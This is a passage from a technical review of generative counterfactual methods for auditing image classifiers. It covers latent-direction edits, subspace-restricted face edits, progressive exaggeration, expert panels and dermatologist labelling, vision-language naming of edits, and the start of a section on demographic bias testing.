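Another experiment uses a later StyleGAN, StyleGAN3, as the image generator. A flow model changes *w* to add or remove a smile, as measured by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On 1,024 generated faces, the edits gave the requested result 70.6% of the time with five rounds of editing and 99.3% with 20. The experiment does not compare the method with any other. Editing *w* can change many style coordinates together, so the success rate does not show which attributes CLIP was using.

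Another comparison that did not use StyleGAN shows that an editor can have a high flip rate but produce little variety. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* tested a GAN-based editor that changed the prediction for most images. Its counterfactuals were far from the originals and much more alike than the originals were, which suggests that the GAN had learned one transformation and applied it to nearly every image. The diffusion editor in the same experiment also strayed far from the originals. Both editors did poorly when only flips within a small distance of the original image were counted.

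## Changing many coordinates at once

StylEx edits one style coordinate at a time so that each edit ideally changes one attribute. But a classifier may respond to a property that the generator spreads over hundreds of coordinates, each with an effect too small for the search to detect. Suppose that raising any one of 400 coordinates by one unit adds 0.02 to a logit. If a step of the same length raises all 400 equally, each moves by only 0.05, but the logit rises by 0.4. Several methods make combined edits like this, but it is then hard to tell which of the visible changes affected the classifier's output.

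### Learning one direction

The simplest combined edit moves every latent code in the same direction. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, trained such a direction to study MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture. Their generator, BigGAN, makes an image from a random code *z* and an object class *y*, such as "cheeseburger". With A for MemNet's score and G for the generator, training looks for the direction θ that minimises the average of:

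L(θ) = [A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α)]²

Here α is the requested change in score. If the original image scores 0.60 and α is 0.1, the loss is zero when the edited image scores 0.70. Training used 400,000 random codes and adjusted only θ. The class never changes, so an edit can make a cheeseburger more memorable but can't turn it into a face.

On 7,500 test images, MemNet's score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, about two thirds of the increase specified in the formula. As the score rose, objects grew, moved to the centre and became rounder or squarer, backgrounds became less cluttered, and colours became brighter and redder. In pictures of dogs, the eyes sometimes became more expressive. Measurements confirmed all of these trends except the change in the eyes, which the researchers did not try to measure.

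Goetschalckx and colleagues also tested whether people more easily remember the images that MemNet scores as more memorable. Online workers watched a stream of images and pressed a key when one reappeared. Raising α from −0.2 to 0.2 roughly doubled the odds that they would recognise a repeat. The researchers then trained another direction only to enlarge the object, and chose step sizes that enlarged it about as much as the first direction had. Over the whole range, this raised the odds by about 19%. Size therefore explains some of the effect, but most of it must come from the other changes.

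The single direction hides alternatives as well as mixing attributes. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) trained several directions for the same score and found that different edits could raise it. It also reports a better match between the requested and actual changes, but its figures for GANalyze are much lower than the original ones:

| Change in score per unit of α | GANalyze, original figures | GANalyze, follow-up's figures | Several directions |
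|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Emotional valence (how positive the image feels) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Aesthetics | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

For aesthetics, the original GANalyze figure beats the new method's, so the improvement there depends on which GANalyze result is right.

GANalyze works only on generated images, because it has no encoder for photographs. It also needs gradients through the scoring network. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) does not need gradients. It finds directions from a single image using only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it would suit an auditor who can query a commercial classifier but cannot inspect its internals.

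### Steering away from known attributes

A direction trained to move a gender classifier's score will mostly turn images of men into images of women, so an auditor learns nothing new from it. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, therefore look for a direction that changes the classifier's output while avoiding changes to the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. Their search doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular attribute beforehand, such as skin tone, as audits for demographic bias usually do.

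Li and Xu represent an attribute as a flat boundary in latent space, with low values of the attribute on one side and high values on the other. The direction w_b is perpendicular to the boundary. The search goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random latent code and move it onto the boundary.
2. Make N images at evenly spaced points along w_b, on both sides of the boundary. For faces, N is 6 and the points run from −3 to 3.
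3. Run the classifier on each image to get the probabilities p₁ to p_N.
4. Adjust w_b and the boundary's position to reduce the loss, and repeat 1,000 times.

The loss has two parts:

L = L_V + λL_⊥

L_V = −ln[(1/(N − 1)) Σ_i |p_(i+1) − p_i|]

L_⊥ = w_b·w_t + Σ_k w_b·w_k

L_V is the *total variation loss*, which is low when the probability changes a lot from one image to the next. For the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average change is 0.14 and the loss is 1.97. A series that jumps between 0.2 and 0.9 at every step has a loss of only 0.36. Minimizing this loss therefore favors erratic responses, which may come from damaged images. AttFind rejects a coordinate if increasing it and decreasing it both raise the score, but this method has no similar check.

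The *orthogonalisation penalty* L_⊥ discourages w_b from pointing the same way as w_t (the direction for the target attribute) or w_k (the direction for any attribute the user already knows about). As printed, the penalty is lowest when w_b points opposite to w_t, which would produce the same images in reverse order. The intended formula presumably takes the absolute value of each product.

Li and Xu first tested the method on classifiers with planted biases, using SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (drawings of simple shapes). In each classifier's training data, one attribute matched the target 90% of the time; for example, large shapes might nearly always be hearts. They ran 480 combinations of target, bias and generator, and gave the method all the other labelled attributes as known ones.

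Li and Xu scored each result by the absolute cosine between directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The comparison methods are designed to find disentangled directions without using the classifier, and Li and Xu then picked the direction that changed the classifier's output most. One set of directions consists of the latent axes of variational autoencoders (VAEs), the type of generator used in this test. The other set comes from the Hessian Penalty, a training method that encourages directions to act independently.

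| Images | Method | Cosine with the planted bias | Cosine with the target | Best result in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | VAE axes | 0.21 | 0.16 | 17% of settings |
| SmallNORB | Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 32% |
| SmallNORB | Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 | 52% |
| dSprites | VAE axes | 0.11 | 0.13 | 22% |
| dSprites | Hessian Penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | 41% |
| dSprites | Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 | 37% |

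Li and Xu prefer to judge a method by the gap between the two cosines. Their method had the largest average gap on both sets of images, at 0.12 on SmallNORB and 0.05 on dSprites. The last column counts the settings in which each method had the largest gap, and theirs came first on SmallNORB and second on dSprites. But these generators have ten latent dimensions, where a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any given direction. None of the methods found a direction closer to the planted bias than a random one would be on average. The penalty did keep w_b away from the target. The cosine may be too strict a test, since a direction can show the right attribute and still include large movements that barely affect the image.

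### Head pose in a gender classifier

For faces, Li and Xu trained two classifiers of perceived gender, one on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and one on a broader collection (FFHQ), and searched the *w* space of two StyleGANs. They had not planted a bias, so they had no known right answer to check their results against. As a substitute, they moved images along existing directions for age, smiling, glasses and head pose, and chose the direction that changed the classifier's output most.

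In the examples they show for both classifiers, that attribute was head pose. Their own search also produced images in which the head turned and the classifier's probability of "male" changed, while the perceived gender stayed much the same. Each step along the directions the search found changed the probability by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points, or more than 50 points over the five steps.

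The match with the pose direction is weak, however. The cosines for the four combinations of classifier and generator were 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28. With 512 dimensions, a random direction would exceed 0.05 about a quarter of the time and 0.07 about a tenth of the time, so only 0.28 is clearly better than chance. Even in that case, most of the movement is at right angles to the pose direction. People notice the head turning, but something less obvious may cause part of the change in score. The independent test with the ready-made pose direction is better evidence that pose matters, though it compared only four attributes. Photographs of the same people from several angles would test the effect of pose directly.

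When Li and Xu listed age, glasses, pose and smiling as known attributes, the search found others. Ten people named what they saw in the images. In three of the four combinations, their most common answers were baldness or hair length, and lighting. In the fourth, the most common answer was age, which the search was supposed to avoid, followed by skin tone. Li and Xu acknowledge that lighting was mixed with beards in some images.

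The penalty might also hide the shortcuts that an auditor most wants to find. If nearly all the women in the training photographs have long hair, the directions for hair length and gender may be almost parallel, so steering away from gender would also steer away from hair length. Li and Xu reply that the penalty is soft, and that training the generator on equally skewed data barely affected their results on SmallNORB. They found the hair attribute in *w* but not in *z*, so whether the penalty hides a shortcut also depends on how well the generator separates hair length from gender.

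Another experiment avoided the problem by using generators that each draw only one category. A cat generator can't turn a cat into anything else, so the search needs no penalty. For a cat classifier, the search varied the shade of the fur. For a bedroom classifier, it varied the number of beds, and for a tower classifier, whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower.

### Confining edits to one part of the face

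In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) make combined edits easier to interpret by deciding in advance what may change. They measure faces with existing face-analysis models. A *face parser* marks which pixels belong to the mouth, skin or hair, and a *landmark detector* locates 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes.

Suppose the aim is to change only the mouth. Let J be a table of how fast each mouth pixel changes with each style coordinate. A small step of length α in direction n changes the mouth by about:

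α² nᵀJᵀJn

The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues span a "change" space for the mouth. The same calculation for the rest of the image gives eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, which span a "preserve" space. Li and colleagues keep the directions that lie in both spaces.

Changing several coordinates at once can cancel side effects that changing one alone would leave in. Suppose raising coordinate B by 1 changes the mouth by 5 units and darkens the cheeks by 4, while raising coordinate C by 1 only darkens the cheeks, by 3. Raising B by 1 and lowering C by 4/3 then changes the mouth by 5 units and leaves the cheeks as they were. The cancellation is exact only for small steps, because the table J describes how the image changes near its starting point.

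Restrictions can also be based on other measurements. To change the shape of the mouth, the method moves the mouth landmarks, holds the other landmarks still and preserves the colours. To change skin colour, it shifts the average skin colour but preserves each pixel's difference from that average. A face-recognition network can add a restriction that preserves identity. A space calculated from one or two training images usually works on other images.

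To explain a classifier, Li and colleagues compute the gradient of its logit and move the style values only within the chosen space. They applied this to a classifier of "attractiveness" trained on CelebA, whose labels reflect the annotators' opinions. The classifier's score rose with bigger and darker eyes, redder lips, lighter skin, a smaller mouth and a more pointed face. For a smile classifier, changing the shape of the mouth gave convincing smiles, while changing skin colour gave no valid counterfactuals. Edits to the eyes also raised the smile score, but only one example showed laughter lines, so restricting where an edit occurs does not guarantee that people can interpret it.

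Li and colleagues compared their mouth edits with the 20 coordinates that Wu and colleagues' method ranked highest for the mouth. Only four of those coordinates had a noticeable effect at normal strength, so Li's team edited the other 16 at four times that strength.

| Mouth edits | Change inside the mouth | Change elsewhere | Similarity of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four strongest single coordinates | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.730 |
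| Top four combined directions | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.826 |
| Top four, with identity preserved | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.899 |
| Other 16 single coordinates, at four times the strength | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.832 |
| Top 20 combined directions | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.893 |
| Top 20, with identity preserved | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.912 |

The four strongest single coordinates were the most local, with 5.3 times as much change inside the mouth as outside it, compared with 4.8 times for the top four combined directions. Combining coordinates instead gave a wider choice of usable edits and preserved the person's identity better.

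Some edits, mostly those based on landmarks, still affected regions outside the intended one. Controls for the outline of the face also transferred poorly between images. For an audit, the more serious limit is that someone has to choose what to measure. An auditor could use a parser that marks eyes, lips and skin to test the eye region, where eyeliner might show up, but could not test a text marker on an X-ray unless someone had thought to measure it.

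### Redrawing the image for a requested score

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a generator for one classifier, and this generator determines the edits. It takes a photograph and a target score, and redraws the photograph so that the classifier returns that score. Raising the target from 0 to 1 in steps gives a series of images in which the signs of a class gradually become stronger.

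The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins. An encoder E turns the photograph x into a code, and the generator G draws x_c = G(E(x), c) for the requested bin c. The original photograph's own bin is c₀, f is the classifier, and p_c is the requested probability. Training combines these losses:

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, L_D | −min(0, D(x, c₀) − 1) − min(0, −D(x_c, c) − 1) | Tell real images from redrawn ones in each bin |
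| Generator, L_G | −D(x_c, c) | Make images that look real for the requested bin |
| Classifier, L_f | r + D_KL[p_c ‖ f(x_c)] | Get the requested score |
| Reconstruction, L_rec | ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁ | Return the original if the score is not to change |
| Cycle, L_cyc | ‖x − G(E(x_c), c₀)‖₁ | Return the original when the edit is reversed |

The objective is a weighted sum in which the reconstruction and cycle losses share a weight. A real image adds nothing to the discriminator's loss if it scores above 1, and neither does a redrawn image that scores below −1. The term r in the discriminator's score measures how well an image fits its bin. It is a sum with one term for each bin below the requested one, so neighbouring bins share most of their terms. The KL term compares probabilities, as in StylEx. It equals 0.09 if the request is 75% and the redrawn image gets 55%.

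Unlike StylEx, this method makes the change in score part of the training, so it needs no search afterwards. Everything that raises the score can change together, so the method doesn't produce a list of separate attributes.

Singla and colleagues tested whether the method exposes a confounder. They trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male, and another on balanced data. A separate classifier then recorded how often the redrawn face had a different perceived gender from the original:

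| Classifier | Asked for a smile | Asked for no smile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on smiling men only | 12% | 35% |
| Trained on balanced data | 7% | 8% |

The difference is clear, especially for requests to remove the smile. In a medical test, they redrew chest X-rays to change a classifier's score for an enlarged heart, and the measured heart size changed as expected. Hearts in the redrawn "healthy" images were similar in size to those in real healthy images, but the match was less close for the diseased images.

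*DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration finds only one way to change each prediction. For comparison, it introduces a modified version whose generator takes an extra input that selects one of several ways to reach the same score.

### Removing changes that the classifier ignores

The smile experiment is ambiguous. The discriminator receives the requested bin as input, so it compares each redrawn face with real faces that got a similar score. If most of the real faces in the "no smile" bin are women, a redrawn man will be atypical of that bin. The generator can then improve its loss by making him look female, whether or not this affects the classifier. The classifier probably did use gender in this case, but the discriminator could have led the generator to produce similar pictures even if it hadn't.

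DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, fixed this by giving the discriminator only the image. Suppose that 30% of all skin photographs show a ruler, that the figure is 80% among those a classifier scores highest, and that the classifier ignores rulers. The generator starts by leaving rulers as they are, so 30% of its redrawn images contain one. With equal numbers of real and redrawn images, the best possible discriminator would give these probabilities that an image is real:

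| | Image with a ruler | Image without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator knows the requested bin (the highest) | 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 73% | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 22% |
| Discriminator sees only the image | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 50% | 0.7/(0.7 + 0.7) = 50% |

With the original design, adding rulers makes the images look more like real images from the bin, and an expert comparing the results would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers. The new design doesn't reward adding rulers, and the cycle loss discourages unnecessary changes.

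DeGrave and colleagues also replaced the generator with one similar to CycleGAN's, which translates images from one style to another. The new generator kept fine details such as hair, which affected some of the skin cancer classifiers they studied. They gradually lowered the weight of the cycle loss from 100 to 3, until people could see the differences between images, with the weights of the realism and classifier losses both at 1. But a weaker cycle loss also gives the generator more freedom to alter things that don't matter.

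Experts then compare two redrawn images, one for a low score and one for a high score, rather than a redrawn image and the original. If the generator slightly blurs every picture, both images are blurry, so the experts will not mistake the blur for an explanation.

An attribute may differ between the two images without being important to the classifier, so DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion that every differing attribute is important is slightly too strong. The discriminator still rejects unusual combinations, so if two attributes nearly always occur together, the generator may have to change both to keep the image realistic. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their images could not separate darker skin from dimmer lighting. Training is also slow, because each combination of classifier and dataset needed its own generator, which took between a week and a month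 to train on one GPU.

### Curved paths through latent space

One can also start from one photograph's latent code and follow the classifier's gradient until the prediction changes, which avoids training a generator for each classifier. This is quick, but it often produces an adversarial example.

Suppose that a faint texture adds 5 to a logit for each unit of movement in latent space, while a visible change in pupil size adds 1. A gradient step moves five times as far along the texture direction as along the pupil direction, and each unit there has five times the effect. The texture therefore accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the change in the logit. The generator may still be able to produce the resulting image, but the image fools the classifier without changing anything a person would notice. This happens because equal distances in latent space do not produce equally visible changes, and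 the gradient does not adjust for this difference.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) replaces the straight step with a *geodesic*, the shortest path under a chosen measure of distance. A geodesic can look curved in latent space, just as the shortest route between two cities looks curved on a flat map, because both spaces distort distance. The method measures distance with the internal features of a *robust* vision model, one trained to resist adversarial examples. Such features respond less to faint patterns and agree better with what people see.

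The path is a series of codes z₀ to z_T in a StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3 generator g. With h_k for the features in layer k of the robust model and w_k for a weight that corrects for the layer's size, the cost, or *energy*, of the path is:

E = (T/2) Σ_i Σ_k w_k ‖h_k(g(z_(i+1))) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

Squaring the distances favours small, even steps. With one layer, a weight of 1 and two steps, moving 3 units and then 1 gives a total of 10, while moving 2 and then 2 gives 8.

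Optimisation has two phases:

1. Start with a line from the original image's code to the code of a real image from the other class. Fix both ends and adjust the points between them to reduce the energy.
2. Release the far end and add a classification loss, whose weight gradually increases. At intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the original and already has the requested class, make it the new end, and continue from there.

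Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier latent-space methods on three image datasets. They present their method as an answer to Browne and Swift, who argued that no measure of distance could separate explanations from adversarial examples. But the method's own distance measure works by using features that already correspond to things people recognise, which supports part of Browne and Swift's case.

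The measure may not exclude faint patterns by itself, because a robust model hardly responds to them and adding one barely increases the energy. If such a pattern changes the classifier's prediction, nothing obvious in the second phase rules it out. Starting from a real image of the other class probably provides much of the protection, since the path begins with a large, visible change and shrinks it. However, some of that image's irrelevant features, such as its background or pose, may remain at the end and make the explanation less useful.

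### How they compare with single coordinates

No study has run all these methods on the same classifier, so this comparison rests on how they work and on their separate experiments:

| Method | Separation of attributes | Reach | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single style coordinates | Often good, though some are entangled | Can miss effects that are spread out or need a combination | One short name for most edits |
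| Learned direction | Poor; a penalty can keep out known attributes | Anything the generator draws, but one mixture per direction | Viewers must untangle the mixture |
| Restricted subspace | Good when the measuring models are accurate | Only the regions and properties chosen in advance | Easiest, because the name comes first |
| Progressive exaggeration | Poor; the revised version leaves out more irrelevant changes | Wide, but usually one route per image | Experts must list the differences |
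| Geodesic path | No mechanism for separating attributes | Wide, within what the robust model can detect | Intermediate images help, but have no names |

Changing many coordinates at once matters most for the combinations described earlier, such as when a classifier responds only if both pale skin and narrow vessels are present. A generator trained to reach a high score could learn to add both, but the resulting images would not show that both were necessary. An expert might therefore report paler skin and narrower vessels as two independent signs.

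When the edit uses StyleGAN, an auditor can partly separate the attributes that changed together. The auditor could start from the fully edited image, return one style coordinate at a time to its original value, and record how much of the change in score disappears. In the example with skin and vessels, reversing either one would remove the whole effect, which would show that the classifier needs both. The generators used for progressive exaggeration have no style coordinates to reverse, so people have to separate the attributes by what they can see and describe.

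## How experts name the attributes

An expert has to put the visible change into words, whether a method produces a numbered style coordinate or a pair of redrawn images. The expert looks for what several examples of a coordinate have in common, or lists the differences between the two images in a pair. Lang and colleagues had a panel discuss their coordinates, while DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists label hundreds of pairs independently.

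### A panel that discusses each attribute

The panel had nine members: a radiologist, two ophthalmologists, two machine learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a biomedical scientist. The radiologist took part only for chest X-rays and the ophthalmologists only for eye images.

There was not enough time to discuss everything, so one expert in each field chose the attributes beforehand. Of the 42 that had passed the automatic search, the panel discussed 15: six of 12 for the front of the eye, three of 13 for the retina, and six of 17 for chest X-rays. The review then went through these steps:

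1. The panel members learned how StylEx works and saw animations from a cat-or-dog classifier, including some that were hard to interpret.
2. They received the medical attributes one at a time. For each, they saw five animated images and the resulting changes in the classifier's prediction.
3. The clinicians described the change in plain language and noted any known link to disease.
4. The social scientists and the human-computer interaction specialist read the clinicians' notes and added their own evidence and questions.
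5. Each expert reviewed all the notes alone and searched the literature in their own field.
6. The panel met to discuss the attribute. Members usually reached agreement, but they did not have to, and they recorded competing explanations that remained plausible.

The experts were given written prompts about influences from society, the community, the clinic and the individual patient. One set covered the layout of hospital rooms and the experience of using the imaging equipment, which a clinician might not think to mention.

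Discussion made some names more precise. The engineers first described the haemoglobin attribute as "eye makeup", and the wider panel narrowed this to black eyeliner. The narrower name matters for later tests, because photographs chosen for "eye makeup" might show mascara or eyeshadow instead. It also led the panel to ask whether the result would be the same for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

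The choice of attributes is the weakest part of this procedure. The expert judged clarity, redundancy and realism, which included whether the change looked physiologically plausible. A strict plausibility test would remove many shortcuts, such as a text marker on an X-ray, which has nothing to do with physiology. Eyeliner passed, so the expert evidently did not apply the test that strictly. But none of the three criteria measures how strongly an attribute affects the classifier, so the panel may never have discussed some of the most influential ones.

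Panel members could also influence one another, since the social scientists read the clinicians' description before commenting. Only one radiologist took part, so the names for chest X-ray attributes had no independent check. Seeing the prediction change could also encourage people to find a reason for it.

In one case, the medical experts did not know at first which direction the effect went. They were looking at the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. They expected a thicker ring to go with worse blood-sugar control, but the classifier associated it with better control, so the team went back to the dataset for an explanation. If the experts had known the direction from the start, they might have found a plausible medical reason for it and never noticed that it contradicted what they would have predicted.

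### Sorting the associations into four categories

Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, describe the same panel and how it classified each association between an attribute and a prediction:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Known association | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye, and low haemoglobin |
| Known in the clinical literature, but could need more statistical work | Wider retinal veins, and smoking |
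| Novel association that needs investigation | More conspicuous bones on a chest X-ray, and Black race |
| Strong likelihood of confounding or other bias | Larger upper lungs, and a lower predicted probability of Black race |

The first two categories differ in whether social factors or other illnesses could explain the association. For example, smokers often have heart disease, which may also affect the retinal veins.

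The categories can overlap. The panel classed bone visibility as novel, but it would also have fit the second category, since Lang and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported differences in bone density between racial groups. The panel would not treat the association as biological because of the history of racism in medical research and because the dataset did not record many environmental influences on bone.

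The panel can also put an attribute in the wrong category if its name is wrong. For example, if the edit to the vessels also slightly changed the colour of the whole eye, the panel could categorise the attribute as a known sign of anaemia when the classifier was responding to the colour.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that panel members bring their own biases and cannot consider every explanation. They add that the discussion needs mutual respect and good facilitation so that members' status does not decide the outcome. The panel's members came from varied backgrounds only by chance. Because the study included a classifier of race, Bennett and colleagues think they should have specifically recruited people who identify as Black and have experienced racism.

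### Dermatologists who label pairs separately

DeGrave and colleagues studied five skin cancer classifiers on ordinary clinical photographs and on dermoscopic images, which a doctor takes through a magnifying instrument. For each classifier, they redrew every original image once as benign and once as malignant.

The researchers first removed image pairs that fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then checked the rest for visual flaws, and either could reject an image. An original image stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers.

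This rule lets researchers compare the classifiers on the same lesions, but only 92 of the 889 images in a clinical collection passed it. If the five results were independent, a pass rate of about 64% per classifier would produce a number that small. The rule may therefore favour lesions that are easy to redraw. DeGrave and colleagues added 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match the number of clinical ones, which made 960 pairs in total.

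The dermatologists labelled the pairs in two stages:

1. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then typed in every difference they could see. For each difference they recorded a direction: only in A, more in A, only in B, more in B, or simply "different".
2. The researchers grouped similar phrases, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list of standard terms. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from this list or type a new term.

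The software mixed pairs from different classifiers, randomised their order, and hid which image in each pair was the malignant version. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

Hiding the labels helps keep the experts' expectations from determining the direction of the difference they report. A dermatologist who believes that melanomas are darker can still see that image A is darker, but does not know which answer would confirm the belief. Mixing the classifiers prevents an expert's growing impression of one classifier from influencing later answers. These precautions are especially useful because the paper credits the image analysis to two of its co-authors.

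The procedure could still influence which attributes the dermatologists name. Asking about melanoma first may turn their attention to its usual signs, and the list of standard terms may draw their attention to attributes that came up early. An attribute that appears in 1% of pairs has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 100 pairs, and people may be less likely to type a new term once they can pick from a menu. However, the form divided attributes into "lesion", "background" and "other", which reminded the dermatologists to look beyond the lesion.

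### Computing the attribute score

DeGrave and colleagues dropped the 4% of images that either dermatologist had marked as impossible to assess because of flaws. They then gave each attribute a score for each classifier and direction:

S(c, a, d) = (1 / (|E| · |I|)) Σ_e Σ_i s(e, c, a, d, i)

Here s is 1 if dermatologist e recorded attribute a in direction d for classifier c and image i, and 0 otherwise. The number of dermatologists is |E|, and the number of images is |I|. The score is the share of all judgements in which a dermatologist recorded the attribute in that direction.

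This invented example has 100 pairs from one classifier and two dermatologists, which makes 200 judgements. The attribute is a pinker background.

| Recorded direction | Dermatologist 1 | Dermatologist 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the benign image | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| More in the benign image | 8 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Different, with no direction | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| More in the malignant image | 20 | 14 | 0.17 |
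| Only in the malignant image | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |

Combining "only" with "more" gives totals of 0.08 for benign and 0.20 for malignant. An attribute has a predominant direction if one total is more than twice the other. Because 0.20 is more than twice 0.08, a pinker background counts as a malignant sign for this classifier, with a strength of 0.20. If the benign total were 0.12, neither direction would predominate, and the strength would be the average of the two totals, 0.16.

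The two-to-one rule prevents small differences from deciding the direction when an attribute comes up often, but it does little for rare attributes. If an attribute has no real direction, each mention is equally likely to go either way. With four mentions, every split except two against two meets the rule, so the rule would assign a direction 62.5% of the time. With 40 mentions, it would do so about 4% of the time.

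The score does not require the dermatologists to agree. An attribute that one of them records in 40% of pairs and the other never records scores 0.20, the same as an attribute that both record in 20%. The study reports how well each dermatologist agreed with the classifiers on which image looks more malignant, but not how well the two dermatologists' lists of attributes agreed.

The study ranked the attributes for each classifier, added up the ranks, and chose the ten attributes with the lowest totals for its main chart. An attribute ranked tenth for all five classifiers gets a total of 50, while one ranked first for a single classifier and thirtieth for the rest gets 121. This method favours attributes that the classifiers share, so a shortcut that only one classifier uses may appear only in that classifier's separate list.

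A high score does not necessarily mean that an attribute has a large effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues explain that the score also depends on how many images the attribute could apply to, what the generator tends to change, and how easily people notice the change. A faint change that strongly affects the classifier could get a low score.

### Changes without a name

Lang and colleagues do not report how many attributes their experts could see changing but could not describe or explain. Choosing attributes for clarity would have excluded many such attributes before the experts saw them.

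If nobody can name the change that a style coordinate makes, an auditor can still list the coordinate by number as unnamed and report how much it moves the classifier's output. In a redrawn pair, however, a change that nobody can describe goes unrecorded. If the dermatologist records only darker pigment, the pigment appears to account for the whole difference in the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues accept that human biases may have kept experts from noticing patterns peculiar to AI.

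Experts may also give an unfamiliar change a familiar name. When the panel saw larger upper lungs, it suggested chronic obstructive pulmonary disease because radiologists would normally consider that first. In its notes, the panel called this "conjecture" and mentioned asthma as another possibility. Lang and colleagues reduce the problem by recording what changed separately from what might explain it, so "larger upper lung volume" remains a usable name even if the proposed disease is wrong.

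This separation did not always hold. For one chest X-ray attribute, the results section describes darker images as overexposed, while the abstract says that underexposure raises the predicted probability of abnormality. "Darker" describes what a viewer can see, but "overexposed" and "underexposed" are claims about how someone took the X-ray. Someone who read only the abstract could change the brightness in the wrong direction when testing the effect.

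### Naming edits with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could name far more edits than a panel can. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) gives such a model an image and its counterfactual and prompts it to describe what changed. A language model then looks for patterns across many descriptions and proposes general rules. The system edits new images to test whether each proposed attribute affects the classifier.

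One test of GIFT used 12 classifiers trained to detect things such as a cyan object or a yellow rubber object in computer-generated scenes. GIFT ranked the correct rule first for 11 of them. In the remaining case the rule was "red metal object", and the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. When the vision-language model described each image in a pair on its own instead of comparing the two, GIFT missed most of the rules.

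The result is encouraging, but the scenes contained simple objects, and the model that described them had been trained on the same kind of scene. For faces, Zablocki and colleagues used a general model, whose proposed signs of an "old" face included a detailed background and a low camera angle. Neither was appreciably associated with the classifier's output, so the system discarded them. A general model might describe subtle changes in a retina less reliably.

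These models can be more biased towards familiar answers than people are. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed five models pictures of well-known subjects with one feature altered, such as a puma with five legs, and asked whether the animal had four. The models were always right about the original pictures but averaged 25% on the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better, but *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that models could still miss the relevant change even when given the original image for comparison, although this usually helped. Those models were also given the attribute to compare, which a model naming an unknown edit would not have.

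Instructions can add to the problem. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), a model receives five candidate labels for each slider that controls an image generator, then writes a final name. Its instructions are to avoid very narrow or awkward names unless the candidates clearly support them. For one slider, the candidates were bronze, gold-coloured, copper, antique and copper-coloured, and the final name was "metallic". That name is sensible for someone using the slider, but in an audit the same preference could turn "thicker black eyeliner" back into "make-up".

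There seems to be no published figure for how often a vision-language model and a medical expert give the same name to a StyleSpace edit. GIFT's test used rules that the researchers had planted, so they knew the right answer. But nobody knows the right answer for a medical classifier, and the model's agreement with an expert would be hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree.

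## Testing face analysis for demographic bias

An audit for demographic bias starts with a known attribute, such as skin tone or perceived gender. The auditor tests whether a classifier does worse on some groups of people and, if so, whether that attribute is the cause. The auditor can't learn this from a StylEx list, which may show that a perceived-age classifier responds to glasses but doesn't show which groups it is less accurate on.

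### Why collected photographs mislead

The usual test sorts labelled photographs by group and compares the error rates. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this with the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. They found that three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

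Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, argue that such a result may reflect the photographs as much as the classifiers. Very few of the men in the parliament portraits have long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. If a classifier tends to mistake short-haired women for men, it will make more errors on dark-skinned women even if it ignores skin tone. Here is an invented example:

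| | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 10% | 70% |
| Error rate for short hair | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate for long hair | 2% | 2% |
| Overall error rate | 3.8% | 14.6% |

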